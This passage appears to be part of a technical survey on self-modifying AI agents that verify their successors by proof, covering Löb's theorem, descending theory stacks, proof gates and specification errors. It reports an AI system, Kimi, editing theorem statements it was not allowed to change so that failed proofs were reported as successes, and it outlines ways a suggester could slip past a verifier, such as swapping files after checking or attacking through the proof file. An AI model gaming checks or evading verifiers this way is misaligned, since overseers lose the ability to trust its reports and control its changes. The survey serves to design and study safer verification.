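An agent that starts with T₇ can use up its seven rewrites quickly, because every action in this model installs a successor. Even moving its arm requires the agent to step down from T₇ to T₆, unless the move is its fallback action or it can justify the move in some other way. At one decision per second, it would reach ZFC in seven seconds. Starting with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would extend this to about eleven and a half days.

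The builders can also start with a theory that contains every Tₙ. The agent can then pick any level n for its first successor and need not settle the number in advance, but each later successor must have a lower level than the one before. Logicians can extend the stack through the infinite ordinals, which number the positions after all the finite ones. This still allows only finitely many rewrites, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

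The same countdown prevents the procrastination paradox. The agent with T₇ can put off pressing the button, and so can its successors, but the agent with T₀ has no argument for waiting and presses it. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the paradox with a mathematician who proves a theorem by pointing out that an advisor has already proved it. The advisor's proof relies on the advisor's own advisor in the same way, and so on through infinitely many people, so nobody has proved the theorem directly. If each advisor has to use a weaker theory than the student, the chain must stop at someone who does.

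### An endless sequence of sound theories

To allow unlimited rewrites, the sequence of theories must have no last member. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "waterfall" is such a sequence, in which each theory adds the reflection schema for the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof that exactly one sequence fits this definition, even though it looks circular.

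Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in an infinite sequence proves the full soundness of the next, then none of them correctly describes the ordinary natural numbers.

Fallenstein therefore asks for less. In the 2013 report's sequence, each theory proves only that the next is consistent:

Tₙ = PA together with "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

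The condition ψ(n) is that n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction. For any particular n, PA can decode n and check this. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. T₀ is now the strongest theory, and the theories become weaker as n increases.

Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that Gödel's second theorem forbids such a sequence only if it returns to an earlier theory. If T₀ proved the consistency of T₁, T₁ that of T₂, and T₂ that of T₀, then T₀ could combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had already shown that a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories of this kind.

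Fallenstein's proof that the theories are consistent runs as follows.

1. Work in ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a ZFC proof of a contradiction.
2. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ has no effect, and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA with the axiom that PA is consistent. Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
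4. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
5. Now step outside ZFC and suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can verify any particular contradiction in T₀, so by line 4 it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.
6. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The same holds for every later theory, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that it is and that it is not.

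The theories are also sound, since the one axiom each adds to PA is true. If ZFC contained a contradiction, the sequence would be an ordinary descending stack that ends at PA. The construction works because PA cannot rule this out for all n at once, although it can for any particular n an agent reaches.

### Which goals the sequence can handle

Consistency is a weak guarantee in general, but it is enough for statements of the form "at all times t, C(t)", where a finite calculation can check C(t) for any t. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves a false statement of this form. Then C fails at some time, and PA can prove this by calculation. Tₙ₊₁ includes PA, so it proves both the statement and a counterexample to it, which makes it inconsistent. Tₙ can carry out this argument and proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can conclude that any such statement Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

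"The world is never destroyed" has this form if a program could simulate the world up to any given time. A comparison of expected utilities normally does not, because it may depend on the whole infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares solve this by discounting. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected utility received at time t, again between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be weights with a finite total. The target theorem becomes

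Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, f(o), t)

where both sums run over all future times. They show that this is equivalent to a statement about finite sums. For all times T and T′:

(the weighted utility of a up to T) + (the total weight after T) ≥ (the weighted utility of f(o) up to T′)

The left side gives the proposed action the highest possible utility at every time after T, and the right side gives the default action no utility after T′. If the proposed action is at least as good as the default, the inequality holds for every T and T′. If it is worse, the inequality fails once T and T′ are large enough that the remaining weights can't make up the difference.

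For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the proposed action yields 0.5 at every step while the default yields 0.6. After three steps, the left side is 0.5625 and the right side is 0.525, so the inequality still holds. After four steps, the left side is 0.53125 and the right side is 0.5625, so the inequality fails, and a finite calculation shows that the action is worse.

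An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore trust a successor's proofs in Tₙ₊₁ that one action has at least as much discounted utility as another. Fallenstein and Soares state, without giving all the details, that this yields an argument similar to the earlier one for approving successors, with no limit on the number of rewrites. The original design only needed expected utility to be defined, but this one needs a utility function for which a program can compute the expected utility at each time, at least in principle.

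The theories lose little strength along the sequence. Each one proves the consistency of the next, which the next theory does not prove. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength.

The button goal does not fit a discounted sum, because a press is worth 1 whenever it happens and discounting would give distant presses less than that. Fallenstein's argument also gives an agent reasoning in Tₙ no grounds to trust a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that someone will eventually press the button, so the agent cannot use the argument to justify waiting.

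Other endless sequences can support somewhat more trust. Łełyk and Walsh cite one in which, whenever a theory proves that a checkable event will happen at some time, the event does happen. Each theory also proves that this is true of the next theory. Agents that used these theories could trust one another's proofs that someone will press the button. These proofs are never wrong, so the agents could not all wait. At least one suggester would therefore have to fail to submit the argument for waiting.

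At the next step up, no program can list an endless sequence of theories that are all correct about statements of the form "from some time on, C always holds" and that each prove the next theory correct about such statements.

### Reflection in a working proof assistant

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implement a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant that people use to check proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). The user proves theorems in "outer" HOL, which contains a formal description of the same logic, called "inner" HOL.

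Fallenstein and Kumar combine two results to show in outer HOL that a sentence φ is true if inner HOL proves it. Earlier work had shown that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies inner HOL's axioms. Their software builds one particular model and proves that φ has the same meaning inside it as outside. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model, and therefore true.

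The software can do this for almost any sentence, including false ones. As with Goodstein's theorem in PA, "if HOL proves φ, then φ" can be true because HOL does not prove φ. Löb's theorem does not apply because outer HOL assumes, and inner HOL does not, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which provides enough room for the model. To trust proofs that assume n such cardinals, outer HOL must assume n + 1.

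This looks like the descending stack again, but a technique called model polymorphism removes the fixed limit. Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that can replace itself. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs a new version v only with a HOL proof of

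for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)

Under Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle, if HOL proves this sentence, then for every t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v). One can then show in three steps that the initial version, v₀, meets its own requirement.

1. For t = 0, the builders verify the behaviour of v₀ up to its first update. This gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. For t + 1, assume LCA(t + 1). Any version v that v₀ installs comes with a proof, so by the reflection principle v is safe for t updates.
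3. Since v₀ is safe until it installs v, and v is then safe for t updates, v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates.

This proves the required sentence for v₀, so v₀ would accept a copy of itself. Each update uses up one cardinal, but it also leaves one fewer update to cover. An agent with T₇ has its limit built into its theory, whereas here the number of updates is a variable in the sentence, so every generation can use the same logic and requirement.

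To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, the builders must believe LCA(t) for every t. LCA(t) holds for every t if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinite size with very many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists often study the assumption that one exists, but ZFC does not prove it if ZFC is consistent.

The method deals with one finite number of updates at a time, which suits requirements such as never overwriting a certain file. For the button, the builders might require that, after t updates, either someone has pressed it or the system is still waiting. A system that never presses the button meets this requirement for every t, so the method doesn't guarantee that the button will ever be pressed, although it leads to no false theorem.

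### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver keeps a single theory and weakens what it claims about its own theorems. A sentence is assertible, in this sense, if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver starts with a theory S that extends PA and adds a predicate for assertibility. The new axioms include these:

- If φ holds, then φ is assertible.
- If φ → ψ is assertible and φ is assertible, then ψ is assertible.
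- "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when every φ(n) is assertible.
- All the theory's main axioms are assertible.

The theory omits the release principle, "if φ is assertible, then φ". Weaver considers it circular because it would affirm every justification, including those that use the principle itself. The theory also omits "φ or not φ" for sentences about assertibility, because including it would make a contradiction assertible.

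The extended theory proves, in a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. This follows by going through a proof line by line, since the axioms are assertible and each inference leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence. Löb's theorem does not block this, because the theory proves that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true. Weaver also shows that if S is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on for any number of layers.

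The verifier could then accept an action given a proof that its target theorem is assertible. When a helper reports a proof of φ, φ is assertible, so the machine need not check the proof line by line. The relaxed rule that accepts a proof of □φ already allowed this, but assertibility covers two more cases. A proof of "φ or □φ" is enough, since φ is assertible in either case. If the theory proves that every φ(n) is provable, it can also prove that "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible.

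A successor with exactly the same rule remains a problem. Suppose the successor acts on a proof that φ is assertible. The parent can show only that it is assertible that φ is assertible, and it would need the release principle to remove the extra layer of assertibility. Löb's theorem rules out any other general way to remove it. If the theory proved "if it is provable that 0 = 1 is assertible, then 0 = 1 is assertible", it would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, which contradicts Weaver's result.

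The builders could let the parent act on seven layers of assertibility, its successor on six, and so on. Every generation would then use the same theory, but the system could again be rewritten only seven times. Endless delay does not return, at least if one can describe the button in arithmetic. To justify such delay, the theory would have to prove that a false sentence, "waiting is worth at least 1", is assertible under some number of layers.

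### Logics without one of Löb's conditions

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, on the ground that abandoning it would break with the whole history of Western philosophy. Löb's proof needs self-referential sentences and counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. The paper argues that a model of a human-like reasoner must include self-reference, and D1 and D2 belong to every logic in the standard family. It therefore gives up D3, which for knowledge means that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Without D3, line 5 of Löb's proof fails.

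Giving up D3 is not enough for an agent that keeps the truth axiom, because a shorter argument works without D3. Let κ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know κ".

1. If the agent knows κ, then κ is true, so the agent does not know κ. The agent therefore does not know κ.
2. This is just what κ states, so κ is true, and the logic has proved it.
3. By D1, the agent knows κ, which contradicts line 1.

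Richard Montague published a general result of this kind in 1963. A logic of knowledge with the truth axiom and D1 must either exclude sentences like κ or weaken another assumption. The argument does not apply to logics of belief, because an agent may believe something false. Dropping D3 is more promising for those logics.

The builders of a verifier cannot simply drop D3, because it follows from the ordinary definition of a proof in theories such as PA and ZFC. To avoid it, they would have to base the agent's decisions on a notion other than provability, and then show that this notion still supports the calculations the parent needs. Even without D3, an agent that may assume that everything it will later know is true can still put off pressing the button forever, because the argument for waiting does not use D3.

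### Trust in one's own probabilities

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes Christiano and colleagues' system, which assigns probabilities to sentences instead of proving them. If the probability it assigns to a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Christiano reached this result by using a fixed-point theorem to show that some assignment of probabilities agrees with what it implies about itself.

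The word "strictly" makes the principle consistent. Take a sentence λ that is equivalent to "the probability of λ is less than 0.5". If λ's probability were less than 0.5, the system would be certain of this and would give λ probability 1. If it were more than 0.5, the system would be certain of that and would give λ probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The system is certain that the probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or between any closer limits on either side of 0.5, but it cannot be certain that the probability is exactly 0.5.

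The system can thus describe its own probabilities to any accuracy short of perfect, but the remaining uncertainty does not prevent endless delay. Suppose an agent may put off pressing a button if it considers it sufficiently probable that a later version will press it. The agent knows that its next version will either press the button or find it sufficiently probable that a later one will. If the agent trusts that version's judgement, it has a reason to wait, and so does every later version. Fallenstein proved in 2014 that a formal version of this argument applies to Christiano and colleagues' system.

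A negative result about one system does not rule out probabilistic agents in general. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities, and they add basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

Such results don't explain why anyone should trust the probabilities. The discussion of *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post, considers logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Logical induction has a self-trust theorem, but the theorem describes long-run behaviour and allows a finite amount of bad judgement along the way. A verifier that approves a dangerous successor during that period may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

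### What restrictions achieve: the chocolate model

Builders can also restrict which successors the verifier may accept, instead of strengthening what it can conclude. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* offers a simple model for comparing such restrictions. In this model, a program X is either asked whether it would like some chocolate, or given the source code of a program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor.

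X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes, every successor those successors accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can consult an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence, so it never misses a proof.

Every program in the table says yes to chocolate. They differ in when they accept Y.

| X accepts Y only if | Accepts itself | Accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner | Accepts losers |
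|---|---|---|---|
| (never accepts) | No | No | No |
| Y has the same source code as X | Yes | No | No |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | No | Yes | No |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | Yes | Yes | Yes, all of them |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and demands a proof of this same condition from its successors | Yes | Yes | No |

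A program X that accepts only its own source code needs no proofs to win. X is the only program in the chain, so it wins as long as it takes the chocolate. But X rejects even trivial improvements, such as a copy that corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, as well as a copy that does the same thing twice as fast.

The natural alternative is a program whose verifier accepts any successor that PA proves to be a winner. This program is a winner if PA is sound, but PA cannot prove that it is a winner. To do so, PA would have to prove "if PA proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner" for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that those programs are winners.

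Suppose X accepts Y whenever PA proves the sentence ω, "if X is a winner, Y is a winner." X then accepts itself, since ω is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every other program, including those that refuse chocolate. To see why, suppose PA proves ω. Then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, ω is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ω → ω, and by Löb's theorem it proves ω for any program Y.

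Counting the steps to a loss repairs the rule. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, and in two if it accepts a program that refuses. X now requires a proof that for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, neither can Y. X takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two, and so on. Löb's theorem no longer gets losing programs accepted, because X's acceptance of Y lets one prove in PA only that if X cannot lose within n steps, Y cannot lose within n − 1, while X requires a proof that Y cannot lose within n.

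A comment on the post suggests another rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. This rule lets X accept itself, but no successor can be more permissive than its parent.

*Working through a small tiling result* takes a different approach, shown in the last row of the table. X proves that each later successor will come with a proof that it is good, rather than proving in advance that they are all good. To accept itself, X needs to establish only that it takes chocolate and requires such proofs, which is obvious from its code. The builders believe that PA is sound, so they can conclude from outside the system that successors with these proofs are good. The rule is still brittle, because X rejects a successor that would act on a proof that a suitable proof exists, for the same reason that a parent cannot approve a successor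 that accepts one more box than the parent does.

These rules succeed partly because a losing program always loses after some definite number of steps. An agent that never presses the button also fails its goal, but not at any particular step. Suppose an agent may wait whenever its next version will either press the button or have a proof of this same condition. The agent can then read its own code and prove that waiting is allowed. Every later version can do the same, so no version ever presses the button. Requiring each successor to have identical source code does not prevent this, since an agent that waits leaves an identical agent in its place.

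### Rewriting everything except the verifier

A less severe restriction holds constant only the part of the agent that approves changes. A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that each agent act only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and build only successors that follow the same rule. Fallenstein and Kumar describe how an operating system could enforce this. Before installing a new version, the system requires a proof that the version behaves safely until the next replacement. It also checks that the new version either contains an exact copy of the current replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, or has no replacement mechanism.

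The proof only has to cover what happens up to the next replacement, so it never has to establish that T is sound. The builders establish once, from outside the system, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that whatever T proves is true. Each version is therefore safe until it installs the next, which has passed the same check.

A suggester-verifier agent can still improve its suggester without limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the suggester, so the builders can let the agent replace it without any proof, as long as the new one stays isolated and has to finish in time. The new suggester could have better search methods, a larger language model or new ideas about where to look for proofs.

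If a successor's verifier must match the original text exactly, the agent cannot introduce a faster proof checker or a more compact proof format, or even fix a bug in the verifier. The agent also cannot adopt new axioms, even if its builders would accept them immediately, or correct a mistake in the definition of expected utility. To spread itself over many computers, it must take the original verifier with it. The builders could allow some of these changes by accepting a proof that the new checker passes nothing the old one would reject. Such a proof concerns only how the two programs behave, so the theory T does not have to prove its own soundness, but this requirement still rules out stronger axioms. Amin goes further with a gate whose rules can be changed through another gate one level up.

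A fixed verifier can still oversee a growing theory. In *climber*, a small program that follows the pattern Amin describes, a language model proposes new axiom schemas for a simple logic. Each proposal must include a Lean proof that every instance of the schema is true, and the program admits the schema only if Lean's kernel accepts the proof. Typical runs add principles of classical logic, such as "if not-not-φ, then φ". In a separate demonstration, the program adds the reflection schema for its starting logic, and the enlarged logic proves that the starting logic is consistent, which the starting logic provably cannot do. Lean can certify this addition because it is much stronger than either logic. Lean cannot certify its own soundness by the same method.

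The restriction to safety "until the next replacement" also limits which goals a fixed verifier can serve. It suits requirements that can be checked separately for each version, such as never overwriting a file. It doesn't ensure that the agent ever presses the button, because each delay of one more step is harmless until the next replacement. If the builders instead compare full expected utilities, the value of an action again includes everything the successor will do, and the Löbian obstacle returns.

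### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What the verifier can approve | Main cost | Can the agent put off a task for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending stack | A fixed number of successors, seven from T₇ | Each successor has a weaker theory | No, the last agent acts |
| Fallenstein's endless sequence | Unlimited successors, for goals that a finite calculation can refute | Needs discounted utility that a program could compute | No, but the button goal does not fit |
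| Fallenstein and Kumar's model polymorphism | Successors with the same logic, for any finite number of updates | Assumes ever more large cardinals | It never proves that delay is harmless, but cannot guarantee action |
| Weaver's assertibility | Proofs from helpers, and successors with a stricter rule | Same-rule successors add a layer that the parent cannot remove | No, if S is sound |
| Logics without D3 | Nothing directly, since D3 holds for ordinary proofs | Needs a substitute for provability | Yes, if the agent assumes that its later knowledge is true |
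| Christiano and colleagues' probabilities | No proven method for approving successors | Self-knowledge is slightly inexact | Yes, in almost the original form |
| Proof that later proofs will exist | Itself and every provably good successor in the chocolate model | Rejects some good successors that accept indirect proofs | Yes, if the goal has no deadline |
| Identical source code | Exact copies | No improvements at all | Yes, if being identical is sufficient |
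| Fixed verifier | Any new suggester, and other parts with a proof of safety until the next replacement | No better checker, axioms or target theorem | Yes, if each delay is harmless on its own |

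## What else the verifier must get right

The remedies in the previous section concern only one premise, that whatever the successor's theory proves is true. Even if this premise holds, a verifier can still reject many good changes. It can also accept a harmful change if its checker has a bug or if the target theorem does not express what the builders wanted.

### Why no gate accepts every improvement and nothing else

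A gate is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change, whether by proof, test or classifier. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves a limit on every gate that always reaches a verdict.

The paper treats an agent as a program p and its proposed replacement as a program q. A program's score, J, is 1 if the program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The replacement is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). No gate that always halts can be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement).

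To see why, let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let V be any gate that always halts. Then let q be the following program:

1. Run V to find out whether it accepts q as a replacement for p.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own text, so q can carry out the first step. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

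The paper notes that this result is close to Rice's theorem, which already implies that no program can decide which programs are improvements. The paper's proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the gate by using the gate's verdict. The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as its expected reward, as long as some program scores higher than another.

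Giving the gate an easier task does not help. Suppose it only has to search a list of candidates and return one improvement if there is any, and that it can read the code of the program that produces the list. The list has q at the top and copies of p everywhere else. This time, q outputs 0 if the gate returns q, and 1 otherwise. If the gate returns q, then q is not an improvement. If it doesn't return q, then q is the only improvement on the list, and the gate has missed it.

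Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. If it halts for every sequence of tosses, a second program can try every sequence, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept whenever that probability is at least 1/2. The second program would be a gate that never makes a mistake, which the theorem rules out.

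Even if builders keep the gate's code secret to stop a suggester from constructing q, q still exists, and the suggester may learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. A gate that changes with experience has the same weakness, because for every state it can be in, some candidate defeats it. The theorem concerns only fully automatic procedures, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

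Builders can still have either property on its own, since a verifier is sound if it rejects everything and complete if it accepts everything. The suggester-verifier agent keeps soundness and gives up completeness.

### True improvements that a proof checker rejects

Suppose a verifier accepts only proofs of at most N symbols, since any real computer has some such limit. Let T be its theory and let p again be a program that outputs 0. The candidate q now works as follows:

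1. Go through every string of at most N symbols and check whether it is a proof in T of "J(q) > J(p)".
2. If one of them is, output 0.
3. Otherwise, output 1.

If such a proof existed, q would output 0, and T would have proved the false statement "J(q) > J(p)". So if T is sound, there is no such proof, q outputs 1, and q is a true improvement. But the verifier rejects q whatever the suggester submits.

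T proves that q is an improvement, because a proof can follow q's finite calculation to the end. But every such proof in T is longer than N symbols. This example only requires T to be consistent. If T had a proof of N symbols or fewer that q is an improvement, q would output 0. T could then also prove that q outputs 0 by following the calculation, so T would be inconsistent.

The argument that q is an improvement took only a few lines here, but it relied on the soundness of T, which T cannot prove. A verifier with a stronger theory that includes the soundness of T could use the same argument to accept q under the same limit, if N is large enough for the argument to fit. The new verifier would then wrongly reject a different candidate. The same is true if the builders keep T and raise the limit.

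Some improvements have no proof in T of any length. Let p search for a contradiction in T and output 1 if it succeeds, and let q output 1 without searching. If T is consistent, p searches forever, so J(p) = 0 and q is an improvement. But a proof in T that q improves on p would also prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a verifier with a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements even if it accepts proofs of any length, because a program can list everything T proves but no program can list all the true improvements.

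Nobody would want to install these particular candidates. They show that a sound verifier must miss some improvements, but not that it misses many useful ones. How many useful ones it misses depends on which changes people want to make and how hard it is to prove things about them.

### Bounded tests and slow decline

A gate can be both sound and complete if the builders settle for a more limited score. They give each program a fixed number of steps, and its bounded score is 1 only if it outputs 1 within that limit. They also limit the number of candidates and the time for producing each one. The gate can then run every candidate up to the step limit and return the first one with a higher bounded score than the current program. It returns only candidates that improve the bounded score, and it always finds one if there is one.

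The earlier construction fails here because q would have to run the gate as part of its own calculation. The gate runs candidates for up to the full time limit, so q cannot finish within that limit, and its bounded score is 0. The limits can differ between proposals, but the gate must be able to calculate them in advance.

The result also covers agents that interact with an environment for a fixed number of steps. It requires a limit on the agent's computation at each step, finitely many actions and observations, and probabilities and rewards that the gate can calculate exactly as fractions. If the probabilities and rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, no program can always decide which of two expected rewards is larger. The gate could then accept only candidates whose advantage exceeds some known margin.

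However, a program with a higher bounded score may be worse at what the builders care about. Suppose there are ten tasks, and a program's true score is the number it solves, however long it takes. The current version solves all ten, but too slowly for the gate to count any of them. Each new version solves one more task quickly and fails one more task altogether.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
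|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the bounded score rises each time, yet the final version solves only half as many tasks as the original. With 2k tasks, the same construction raises the bounded score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. This can happen without a hostile suggester or a program that refers to itself. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so the paper recommends running one periodically.

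Proofs avoid this decline if the target theorem is about the true score. The statement "Version 1 solves at least as many tasks as version 0, however long it takes" is false, because version 1 solves 9 and version 0 solves 10. A sound theory cannot prove it, so the verifier rejects the first update. If every accepted update comes with a proof that the true score does not fall, the score cannot fall over any number of updates.

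Proofs about the bounded score do not give this protection. The statement "Version 1 solves more tasks within the time limit" is true and easy to prove, and a verifier that required only this kind of proof would accept all five updates.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted change to actually be safe. For a suggester-verifier agent, it has six parts, and a mistake in any of them can let a harmful action through.

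- The theory. Suppose the builders add to Lean the axiom that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. This looks harmless, but in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0 and the axiom implies that 5 = 3. The theory now proves every target theorem.
- The checker's code. Lean allows a user to write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. A gate that tests only whether the file compiles would accept any action at all.
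- The wording of the target theorem. If the formal description of an encryption program has the direction of the cipher reversed, a program that decrypts will have a valid proof.
- The model of the world. The earlier proof about two delivery plans relied on both having the same chance of success. If a bridge on the shorter route has since collapsed, the proof is still valid, and the agent sends the van to the bridge.
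- The execution of the accepted action. If the suggester can still write to a program's file after the check, it can submit a harmless program and replace it before the agent runs it.
- The absence of other channels. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, point out that processing Lean source code can itself run code. A suggester could therefore attack the computer with a file that the verifier is still reading, and it would be too late to reject the proof.

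Builders can prevent the file swap by having the verifier record a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes it checked. The agent then runs only a file with that hash. Builders can prevent an attack through the proof file by restricting what the file may contain and checking that it complies before Lean processes it.

The checker's own code also needs checking. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an infinite regress, since whatever verifies the checker needs verifying too. A checker that verifies itself does not end the regress, because an error in it might make it wrongly report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can make an error less likely but can never give complete certainty.

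This applies to tests and classifiers too, so it is no reason to prefer them to proofs. A proof checker has the advantage that it can be small enough for several people to read in full. Builders can also run each proof through several checkers written by different people, so that an invalid proof gets through only if every checker wrongly accepts it. But extra checkers don't protect against a false axiom or a badly worded target theorem, because they would all correctly accept the proof.

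### Specifications that were proved but wrong

Errors in wording are common even in short formal statements. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems for testing AI systems. Each problem has an English description and a formal specification, written in Lean, of what the program must do. The AI system has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification.

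Sosso and colleagues had three AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, work through CLEVER's problems and report any errors. The audit found that 80 of the 161 specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings one by one and accepted all of them.

In 48 of the 80, the error was at least partly a slip in writing Lean, not a misunderstanding of the problem. In fifteen, the writer confused "P and Q" with "if P, then Q". Twelve lacked brackets, so Lean parsed the sentence differently than the writer intended. In four, the writer overlooked how Lean rounds when subtracting or dividing natural numbers.

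Some of these errors would do no harm in a gate. Suppose the builders mean "if the input is valid, the output is correct" but write "the input is valid and the output is correct". The second statement is false for every invalid input, so no program can meet it for all inputs, and the gate rejects everything. The builders would soon notice. Other errors let bad programs through:

- One problem asks for a program that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, among other changes to a message. Missing brackets leave this requirement empty, and a program that returns the message unchanged passes.
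- One specification accepts a program that always answers −1, and another accepts one that always answers "YES".
- A specification for finding the median asks, when the list has an even number of items, for the midpoint between the smallest and the largest.
- A specification for encryption reverses the shift of the letters, so it describes decryption.

Proving a program correct often does not reveal such errors. They affected 81 problems, including one whose specification relies on a faulty helper definition. The three systems proved programs correct for 34, 33 and 24 of these. The system based on Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 where the type of error makes the specification weaker, but on only 21 of the other 64. A specification that is too weak is therefore doubly dangerous in a gate, because it accepts bad programs and is also easier to prove programs correct against.

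Most of the errors came to light when the systems wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to CLEVER's. Builders could check a target theorem the same way, by having several people or systems write it independently and then comparing the versions.

Such comparisons can also mislead. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them, so any two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent. Claude found two equivalence proofs that hold only for this reason. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring an example program that meets each specification. For another 13 problems, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, and no proof can show which one its author intended.

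A suggester may also change the statement instead of proving it. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was not allowed to change, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then had their software restore the original text and check that Kimi had added no axioms. The suggester-verifier design already guards against such edits, because the verifier itself writes out the target theorem.

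CLEVER's problems are short exercises, most of which ask for a single function. A definition of expected utility for an agent in the physical world would be much longer and would leave more room for error. But the builders would have to write only one such definition, and could examine it much more closely than anyone examined the 161 exercises.

### An interpreter that checks changes to itself

Builders can keep the target theorem short by choosing a more modest condition than one about expected utility. Amin does this for an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) with a series of levels. The user's program runs at level 0 and follows rules stored at level 1. Those rules are also programs, which follow rules stored at level 2, and so on. Each rule is ordinary data to the level above it, so a running program can replace the rules it runs on.

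Amin's example concerns the rule for applying a function to its arguments. In this language, (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) normally gives no result, because 2 is not a function. A proposed new rule multiplies a number in first position by the numbers after it, so (2 3 4) gives 24.

The gate accepts a new rule only with a Lean-checked proof that the rule is a conservative extension, meaning that whenever the original rule gives a result, the new rule gives the same result. The multiplication rule meets this condition because it affects only calls that used to fail, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The proof covers every possible call, and the gate accepts the rule.

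Another proposal is a wrapper that doubles every numerical result. Added to the multiplication rule, it would make (2 3 4) return 48 and change the result of (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6. Because it changes an original result, the wrapper is not a conservative extension, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it.

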